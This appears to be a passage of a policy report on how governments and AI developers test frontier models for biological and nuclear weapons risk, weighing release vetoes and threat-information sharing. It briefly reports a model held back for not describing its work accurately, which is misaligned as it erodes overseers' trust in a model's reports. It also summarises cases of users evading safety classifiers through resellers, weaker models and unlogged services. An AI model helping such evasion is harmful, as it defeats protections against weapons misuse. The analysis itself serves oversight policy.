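The order sets up no equivalent process for nuclear or biological capability. It sets no benchmark or threshold for either, and assigns no official to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. The section gives no named role to the Energy Department or the National Institutes of Health, which have many of the relevant specialists, though it allows officials to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

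This may matter little for a large general-purpose model. Such models tend to improve at many things together, so one that is dangerous in biology may well exceed the cyber threshold too. Once the government has access, it could also examine the model's biological capabilities if the developer agreed. But a biological design model that cannot hack would never qualify, however dangerous its designs. Neither would a chatbot that stayed just below the cyber threshold while its virology scores jumped.

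There is a reasonable case for starting with cyber, where early access is most practical. With a month's warning, people who defend computer networks can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in a month, which suggests that biologists would need a longer warning, but the order gives them none.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses that would remain even if the order covered every weapon. Developers may decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the danger. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about the models could also attract spies and hackers. The order provides no new money for this work.

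### Later measures and the remaining gap

Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

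The confidential framework may include biological or nuclear tests. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISSI has a role in the framework, and CAISSI tests chemical and biological capabilities under its own agreements. But because the framework is confidential, developers outside the process cannot know what standard to meet, and weapons experts cannot point out what it omits.

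Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that brought in the Energy Department. According to the Congressional Research Service, Energy, Defense and intelligence officials are to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology, possibly through joint testing. That work mainly protects AI from attackers and doesn't establish when the weapons information a model can provide has become dangerous.

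In late September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but the examples don't include nuclear threats. Each company will have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside evaluator to recheck them, and report to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard notes that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after testing for different things.

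Two bills in Congress would go further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the reviews would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so that description does not clearly include nuclear weapons. The second bill, the ATOMIC Act, would cover nuclear weapons through its testing programme at the Energy Department.

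| Measure | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements and the 2024 memorandum | CAISSI and Energy test | Energy leads tests | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 | No process | No process | Voluntary, cyber only |
| White House Accord | Companies monitor | Not named | Voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | NSA would review | Radiological weapons named | Bill |
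| ATOMIC Act | Not its subject | Energy would test | Bill |

The accord therefore fills part of the gap for biology, but it relies on the companies' own monitoring and on evaluators they hire. The government still depends on the older arrangements between Commerce, Energy and individual developers for nuclear knowledge. If both bills passed, the NSA would review a model for biological risk while the Energy Department tested it for nuclear risk, and a developer might have to satisfy two agencies with different deadlines. CAISSI could coordinate them, but the published descriptions of the bills don't give it that task.

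### Britain's larger institute

Like CAISSI, Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The British institute therefore has roughly $80 million a year to test models from an industry whose leading companies are mostly American.

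The two centres have an agreement with each other, and NIST has announced a joint test of a model before its release. Joint tests let each team check the other's methods and prevent an order from one government from silencing both centres. The British institute still publishes research on frontier models, while the American centre has stopped.

But a larger budget doesn't give British testers the right to see American nuclear secrets. The 2024 memorandum directed the Commerce Department to help connect the Energy Department with foreign governments and outside evaluators, but any British specialist who took part would still face US rules on Restricted Data and on sharing controlled biological information with foreign nationals. British testers also depend on the developers' goodwill. Altman told Axios that working closely with the safety institutes in both countries would become more important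 as models improved. That is encouraging, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

### A centre that an administration can remake

No dedicated law defines CAISSI's work or protects its budget. The administration has renamed it twice and changed its leadership several times. In April 2026 the administration hired a former Anthropic researcher as director and removed him within days. Some officials attributed the removal to the White House's dispute with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

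Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to advance a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. A law would make it harder for an administration to close or redirect the centre, but it would not guarantee much money, because Congress decides separately how much to spend. The centre has lasted without such a law so far, and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived a change of president.

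CAISI's budget is a more immediate limit, since all of it would pay for only a few large laboratory trials. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year, which would bring the centre to about the size of its British counterpart.

The centre has also lost staff, and replacements are hard to find. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job advertisement for the team that evaluates models, cites a "severe shortage of candidates". The work includes biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, but the basic requirement is experience in information technology. Someone hired on that basis could run the tests but would need colleagues elsewhere in government to explain what the models' answers meant.

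Supporters of the centre can reply that TRAINS exists for this purpose. The Energy Department already pays the weapons scientists at its laboratories, so CAISI doesn't need to hire its own as long as the laboratories can spare theirs. The 2024 memorandum leaves each department to cover its own costs, and a laboratory director with urgent stockpile work has little reason to lend a scientist to Commerce for a month.

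### Why the public reports stopped

The centre used to publish some of its assessments, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop while agencies implemented the executive order. CNN reports that the White House had already asked the centre to remove its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that the announcement disappeared from its website within days. The centre continued to test models internally. AP reported in November that it had still not resumed publication, although members of Congress had begun asking in August why it was not publishing.

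The order to stop arose from a dispute over who should test AI. The Journal reported that some officials thought Cairncross was giving a new group work the centre already did. OpenAI supported the centre and wanted it to have more resources. This is evidence that developers consider its testers competent, but OpenAI also has reason to prefer a civilian agency to security officials who might delay a release.

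Some secrecy is justified, as it is for developers' own weapons tests. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations accepted that the government might withhold parts of its framework but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. Members of Congress also need to understand the present system before they can legislate improvements.

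The government could at least publish how many models it had tested for biological and nuclear risk, who took part and how long they had. None of that would help anyone build a weapon, and it would show whether the specialists had enough time.

### Reporting to the White House

CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. AP reported in November 2026 that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The report relies on two anonymous former officials, but an earlier account supports it. CNA, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser.

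Critics fear that political staff could alter the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and a warning about biological weapons might delay a model it considers important to that goal. An informal arrangement makes such pressure harder to trace, because there may be no written instruction for Congress to request.

A White House official gave The Information a more practical explanation, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government makes AI decisions. Others told AP that the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre's findings can help protect people only if they reach officials with the authority to act. But testers can brief the president's staff without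 working for them. Sending the same written findings to the White House and the relevant committees of Congress could give the centre more influence and make any later changes to the findings easier to detect.

### Outside assessors from federal research centres

The executive order may also leave the NSA's decisions unchecked. Several agencies develop the benchmark, but the order doesn't make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the director both powers. If that is right, nobody with the necessary technical knowledge is in a position to catch a mistake by the director.

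In October 2026 the Federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which universities, companies or non-profits run for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation suggested four centres with experience in computing and cybersecurity, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The assessors would examine the evaluation standards, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work in a similar way when it approves cloud computing services.

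AP points out that developers can limit the access of the evaluators they hire or stop using them. Gottheimer adds that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The research centres, by contrast, have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

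Adding assessors would take time and money. The Federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. Time may be harder to find. If the government has a model for 30 days and the assessors need ten, the original testers lose a third of their time. The assessors could avoid this by examining the benchmark before any model arrives and then checking only disputed results.

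Assessors who are independent of developers can still depend on the government. The proposed centres rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and they already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. An assessor in that position may hesitate to say that its sponsor's test is poor. The Federation's plan would be stronger if the assessors also reported to Congress, in a classified session if necessary.

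The four centres specialise in computing because the order concerns cyber capabilities. A nuclear or biological version of the order would need different assessors. The obvious candidates are the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are also federally funded research centres. A laboratory could not credibly review its own test, so the government would need one laboratory to test the model and another to review the test.

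## Deciding whether to release a model

Even a test that two national laboratories agree on only produces a report, and someone else decides what to do about it. Weapons experts who test AI models can warn a developer about a danger, but they can almost never block a release until the developer fixes it. Relman, for example, thought a company's added protections were too weak but had no power to demand more.

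### How a test result becomes an action

The largest developers have published frameworks that commit them to certain steps when a model crosses a given threshold of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process in the most detail. Staff first run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory trial.

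If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards they plan to use, and the group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether those are good enough. The leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leadership can also decide without the group. The group can ask outside experts for an opinion, which it treats as one part of the evidence.

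OpenAI followed this framework in October 2026 for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Rosalind has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Since the weights are identical, the difference in correct answers is probably due to refusals rather than knowledge.

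To estimate what safety training may hide, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Rosalind scored 85%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI rated the model High and restricted it to organisations that show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences and control their own users' access. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped write the test, but OpenAI decides which customers get the model.

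### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow the same broad pattern as OpenAI's framework, but they differ on nuclear weapons and on who signs off:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Lower biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training, using known kinds of weapon | Meaningful help to novices, using known threats | Help to actors with low or medium resources that risks significant harm |
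| Higher biological threshold | Replaces scarce experts in making a novel weapon | Helps an expert make a novel threat, or makes a threat without human help | The same kind of help, but with severe harm |
| Nuclear threshold | None | None, but a subject for research | Shares the two thresholds above |
| Outside review | Compulsory in limited cases | Optional | "As needed" |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An unnamed internal "governance function" |

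OpenAI may soon change its framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought the framework suited its newest systems. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in late October, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026).

Companies rarely withhold a model because it crosses a threshold. When a model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It first gave a model that rating on 1 September 2026, for hacking ability. By late October it was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, which met the same threshold, with added protections to ordinary subscribers. A biologist who persuades OpenAI that a model is Critical might therefore secure stronger safeguards and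 some delay, but the company might still release the model.

All three companies measure uplift against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best models of 2023. This matters because small increases can compound. If each new model made an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the last, no single release would look alarming, but after five releases the attacker would be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

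However, the companies may also consider what competitors have already released. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have weaker protections. If OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve decisions that rely heavily on this argument. The reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

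### The missing nuclear threshold

Anthropic has published more testing of its models for nuclear risks than its competitors have, but it has no nuclear threshold. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but its current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The policy also has a threshold for automated research and mentions weapons development as a field where such research could be dangerous, but for now Anthropic applies that threshold only to AI research.

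OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its tracked risks in April 2025 and made them a subject for further research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with the law, explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and that the physical obstacles are large. If a model turned out to help significantly, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. Google DeepMind's thresholds include nuclear weapons but concern actors with low or medium resources.

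None of the three frameworks therefore has a threshold designed for the possibility that worries Allison and Herzog, that AI could make a weapons programme easier for a capable government. The NNSA can test for this, although a company can fairly object that a threshold is useless if its own staff cannot. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said in advance which NNSA result would require stronger protections.

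### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic gives outside reviewers the most clearly defined role. They receive a nearly complete version of its Risk Report, an assessment published every three to six months, and have 30 days to comment publicly. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. An April 2026 update gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review (Anthropic, 2026).

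The timing of the review limits reviewers' influence. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and reviewers may receive it up to a week later. Reviewers can change a decision only if Anthropic chooses to reopen it. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews earlier in the process.

Biological danger alone doesn't make a review compulsory either. Anthropic must commission one only if the trust requests it, or if a model can largely automate AI research and the public report omits important information. The policy requires reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous AI capabilities can give misleading results, but it doesn't require any who understand weapons. Anthropic may divide the report among reviewers with different specialities, so it could include a virologist, but it doesn't have to.

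Google DeepMind involves outside experts when it considers them necessary. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's framework, welcomes the framework's lower threshold for weapons risks but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement. The framework calls the decision-maker "the appropriate governance function", so an outside biologist with a concern cannot tell from it whom to persuade.

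OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The company now also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It says these requirements slow its releases. A safety case sets out its reasoning step by step, so a weapons expert could challenge the weakest step, but only if they had access to the document.

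### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

The same test result can support opposite decisions. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI multiplied novices' success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a company considers a doubling dangerous. It would add no safeguards if its rule is to add them only when a trial shows a doubling, but it would have to add them if its rule is to do so unless the trial rules out a doubling, because the range extends above two. The rules differ only in the burden of proof, and knowing a lot about viruses isn't enough to choose between them.

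In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards as a precaution, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the report, states that the companies could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

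Anthropic introduced its extra protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find weaknesses, and tighter security for the model's files. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic both set the standard and decided whether it had met it.

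OpenAI has also treated models as dangerous without direct evidence that they were. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. The case concerned hacking, but it shows that a company can act quickly on an uncertain result when it wants to.

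A precautionary rule gives less guidance over time. Once a company cannot rule out that one model helps novices, it can rarely rule that out for a stronger one, so new models keep getting the same rating. Release decisions then depend on whether the safeguards work and whether the model is approaching the next threshold. Weapons experts can still help with both questions by trying to get past the filters with questions an ordinary tester would not think of, and by judging whether a model could replace one of the few people able to design a new weapon.

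The three companies' caution also does not affect many other tools. The Bengio report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

### Two interventions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, mainly because of its hacking ability. No law required the restriction, and Anthropic needed nobody's consent to impose it. Weapons experts therefore had no power to require the restriction or to stop Anthropic from lifting it.

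In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic that restricted foreign access to two of its leading models, Mythos and Fable 5. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that the dispute led to the takedown of both models and that the controls in effect created a licensing system that could later cover other developers. Controls on foreigners could also affect domestic customers, perhaps because a company with a large public service cannot easily tell which users are foreign nationals.

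This dispute also arose mainly from security concerns, not from evidence about biological or nuclear weapons. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Bessent does not oversee AI testing. According to Axios, he and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross clashed over the government's response, while the head of the Commerce Department's testing centre held technical meetings in Washington.

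Executive Order 14409 did not authorise compulsory licensing, but the Commerce Department's use of export controls shows that the government already had something close to a veto, at least over models that foreigners can use. However, the government had not published a threshold for dangerous capability, and the specialists who could judge whether a model had crossed one had no guaranteed role. In a similar dispute over biology, the decision might again depend on which official a worried company happened to call.

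### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its published commitments. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which adds similar duties in 2027, requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

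The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. A company that signs the code assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, and sends a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office. The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and to ask a company to restrict or withdraw one. These powers are greater than those either state law gives a regulator, but they don't include approving models before release.

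These laws cover much smaller disasters than some voluntary frameworks do. In its legal framework, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its voluntary framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in separate documents from its voluntary ones. Keeping them separate lets a company promise more than the law requires, but may also make the extra promises harder to enforce.

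None of the three measures gives weapons experts a say in whether a company releases a model. The EU code comes closest, because it generally calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. But it allows exceptions, for example when a company cannot find a suitable evaluator, and the evaluators do not have to be weapons specialists. In the framework it wrote for California and the EU, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts. Sofi wants companies to submit their weapons evaluations to an outside body with real authority, and thinks existing law falls far short of that.

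### One model under five arrangements

Suppose that a developer plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March. In a small trial, biologists using Heron made fewer serious errors in a virology protocol than biologists using only the internet, but the result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one. Eight outside specialists have questioned the model. Five think it would barely help a novice, and three think it would help a great deal. The times below are rough guides:

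| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Time needed | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Staff and the experts they hire | Days or weeks | The company |
| Company with outside review | Independent reviewers as well | About a month | The company |
| Government advice | Government testers and their specialists as well | Up to about a month | The company |
| Joint consent | The company and an expert panel, equally | Weeks, or longer if they disagree | Either of them |
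| Government veto | The company and a government agency | One or two months, plus any appeal | Either of them |

If the company decides alone, its chief executive may be reassured by a five-to-three vote. The three dissenters have probably signed confidentiality agreements, so nobody outside the company learns that anyone dissented. Companies do sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its instructions or describe its work accurately. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix those faults, because customers would soon have noticed them. That reason is weaker for Heron, because few customers would notice that it could help someone make a weapon.

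Outside review can make the disagreement public. If the company then ignores the three specialists, journalists, customers and employees can ask why. The review can influence the release decision only if the company waits for it. If the company releases Heron on 1 March and the review appears on 20 March, the reviewers can influence only what happens to Heron afterwards, and that doesn't help if the company has already released the weights. Reviewers who know AI but not virology might also confirm that the trial's statistics are correct but miss that the trial tested the wrong step.

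Government advisers can contribute intelligence that the company and most academics don't have about who is trying to make a weapon and what they lack. They might know that a particular group is stuck on the step where Heron helps. But if their advice is secret and the company rejects it, the public may never find out. The company can also stop volunteering its models if the advice becomes expensive to follow. Advisers who know this may soften their warnings to keep their access.

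Under joint consent, a company can release a model only if a panel of weapons experts also approves. None of the three company frameworks includes this rule. Requiring the panel's approval makes it less likely that a dangerous model is released, but more likely that a harmless one is held back. Suppose the company alone would wrongly release 20% of dangerous models and wrongly hold back 10% of harmless ones, and the panel is equally reliable. If their mistakes are independent, they would both approve only 4% of dangerous models, but one or both would reject 19% of harmless ones.

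If two models in every 100 are dangerous, the panel would hold back about 28 extra harmless models for each extra dangerous one it stopped. That could be worthwhile if holding back a model means a month of further tests, but may not be if it means cancelling the model. The panel's benefit would also be smaller if it relied on the company's own trial, because it would repeat some of the company's mistakes. Two parties who disagree about Heron also need a deadline and someone to break the tie, or the model may stay unreleased while they argue.

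Under a government veto, the company cannot release Heron unless an agency approves it. The agency's officials would get the blame for an attack, but probably not for a delayed medicine, so they have a reason to be too cautious. They may also face political pressure to approve the model. An agency without enough specialists might approve whatever the company submits.

### The case for and against a veto

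A veto directly addresses the company's conflict of interest. It also gives weapons experts more influence long before anyone blocks a release, because a company that needs an agency's approval has to answer the agency's specialists. A veto is most valuable for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

The companies' arguments support some kind of common rule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now makes some commitments that depend on what competitors do, and says that outside governance of all relevant developers would probably work best. Sofi quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, which argued that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. A veto over every developer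 selling in a country would remove much of the advantage that a careless developer gains there.

A veto would not remove the advantage of developers elsewhere. A foreign company could publish a comparable open-weight model, and users in the United States could download it. If competitors were six to 18 months behind, as Anthropic expected with Mythos Preview's hacking skills, a veto would delay the danger by at most that long. The delay may be worthwhile if DNA sellers improve their screening or governments prepare vaccines in the meantime. If nobody uses the time, the veto only postpones the danger and causes the developer to lose customers to a competitor. CBS News reports that some opponents of an AI slowdown also argue that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States.

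Delaying a release also delays its medical benefits. Suppose Heron would speed up medical research enough to save 1,200 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. A one-month review would result in 100 more deaths from the delay. If the review always caught the danger, and new safeguards then removed it, the review would prevent an expected 50 deaths for each year of Heron's use. Making up for the delay would take two years, longer than most models stay current. If the chance of danger were 20%, it would take six months.

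The company could reduce the harm from the delay by giving approved laboratories access during the review, as OpenAI does with Rosalind. If those laboratories did 90% of the medical work, the month's delay would cause 10 deaths instead of 100, and at a 5% chance of danger the review would make up for those deaths in about ten weeks. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation shows why a rule that delays access only for unvetted customers is much easier to justify than one that also delays cancer laboratories.

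The strongest practical objection in the United States is that politicians could misuse a veto. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. Axios's account does not show that the dispute caused the controls, but without a published standard, outsiders could not easily tell a safety decision from a punishment. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, has said that the companies should manage any safety risks themselves, CBS News reported. That would avoid political interference but leave the companies' conflict of interest in place.

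A veto on release could also miss the most capable models, because companies increasingly use these internally before selling them, or don't sell them at all. A malicious employee, or a thief who stole the files, could misuse such a model without a public release. A company facing a slow review might also keep a model internal for longer, giving outside experts less chance to examine it.

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, propose making the tests compulsory, while accepting that regulation has compliance costs. Developers of the most capable models would have to evaluate biological risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body such as the Commerce Department's testing centre would set the standards. Companies that passed independent audits could get tax credits, an advantage in government contracts and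 some protection from lawsuits. The proposal would ensure that somebody tested Heron properly, but a test requirement alone doesn't determine what happens when three of eight specialists are alarmed.

A narrow veto could settle that without requiring developers to get permission for every model. An agency could block a release only if its weapons specialists found, in writing and by a fixed date, that the model had crossed a published threshold and that its safeguards were inadequate. A court could then check whether the agency had followed the rules, reviewing classified evidence in a closed hearing if necessary.

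Congress would still have to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the company may then release the model, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through without finishing its review. If the company must keep waiting, the agency has little reason to hurry. Congress could reasonably let a release go ahead after a missed deadline if the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it later, but require an open-weight release to wait for the agency's decision.

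## Passing warnings between developers, governments and defenders

Once a model is on sale, its developer can see who tries to misuse it. Governments may know other things about these people, such as whether their institute has ever worked on weapons. The two sides already have ways to exchange such information in cybersecurity, but according to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), the United States has no established channel for biological weapons.

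The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July paper from a policy group at the Atlantic Council, explains that developers need the government's information about biological threats to build meaningful safeguards. Federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what those models can do.

Suppose a group has a laboratory and money but keeps failing at one stage of its work. An intelligence agency might know this. A developer that also knew could test its model on that stage and watch for users asking about it. But the agency might not know that someone in the group has spent three weeks asking a chatbot for help.

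Deciding which suspicions to pass on is hard. In Time, Hersman and Nelson warn that someone exploring a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a channel reserved for the worst cases would miss early signs. But if developers passed on every suspicion, the people reading the reports would have too many to review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that 1.45 million accounts were banned in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind, or nearly 8,000 a day. If the company reported one ban in every thousand, an agency would receive about eight reports a day from Anthropic alone.

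### Why each side holds information back

Users' conversations contain unpublished research, medical questions and the names of people who have done nothing wrong. Hersman therefore proposes that companies report suspicious patterns, high-risk questions and answers, and findings about their models, but not logs that identify users. This protects privacy, but an agency can't match an anonymous report to a person it already suspects. In a serious case, the agency could ask a court for the name, but that takes time.

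Agencies hold back warnings mainly to protect their sources. If only three people in a foreign laboratory use a certain phrase, asking AI companies to look out for it could expose whoever passed it on. Security clearances offer limited help because they are slow, and Hersman expects them to remain so. An agency can instead write a version of its warning that leaves out the sources and carries a lower classification, much as the NNSA did with the indicators for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

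The law also discourages companies from sharing warnings. Hersman points out that the export controls that complicate biological testing can also penalise a company for passing on its findings. A warning could be used as evidence against the company in a lawsuit or investigation. Competitors that pool information may appear to be breaking competition law, for example by agreeing to keep a product off the market.

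Hersman wants legal protection for companies that share information in good faith, and a rule against using that information to punish them. If Congress drafted the protection too broadly, it could shield careless companies. Congress could avoid this by protecting the act of reporting without excusing the conduct reported. A company that reported a flaw and then ignored it for a year would still be liable for ignoring it.

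Embarrassment can discourage companies and government agencies from sharing information even when the law allows it. A company that reports misuse may have to admit that its safeguards failed, and an agency that asks a company for help may reveal how little it knows.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development.

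The first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a reseller platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had also set it up to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

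Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that disguised the users' location, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users also kept reaching Claude through services that keep no record of conversations. Without those records, Anthropic had less to investigate the second time.

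In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. The third case concerned the virus family that includes smallpox. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant application in about an hour.

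The last two researchers were redesigning toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The classifier let most of their work through because Anthropic designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that no filter can reliably determine a scientist's intent, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified. It banned these two researchers for breaking its rule against using Claude from unsupported regions, which would not have applied to someone doing the same work in Boston.

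The first of the five cases is the only one where Anthropic specifically mentions telling authorities. For the report as a whole, it says it shared intelligence "where appropriate". It does not name the authorities or describe what they did.

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's report. The company withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, saying that it did not claim the scientists meant harm and that naming them could endanger them. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before its release. Their review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but readers still have only the company's summary of the conversations.

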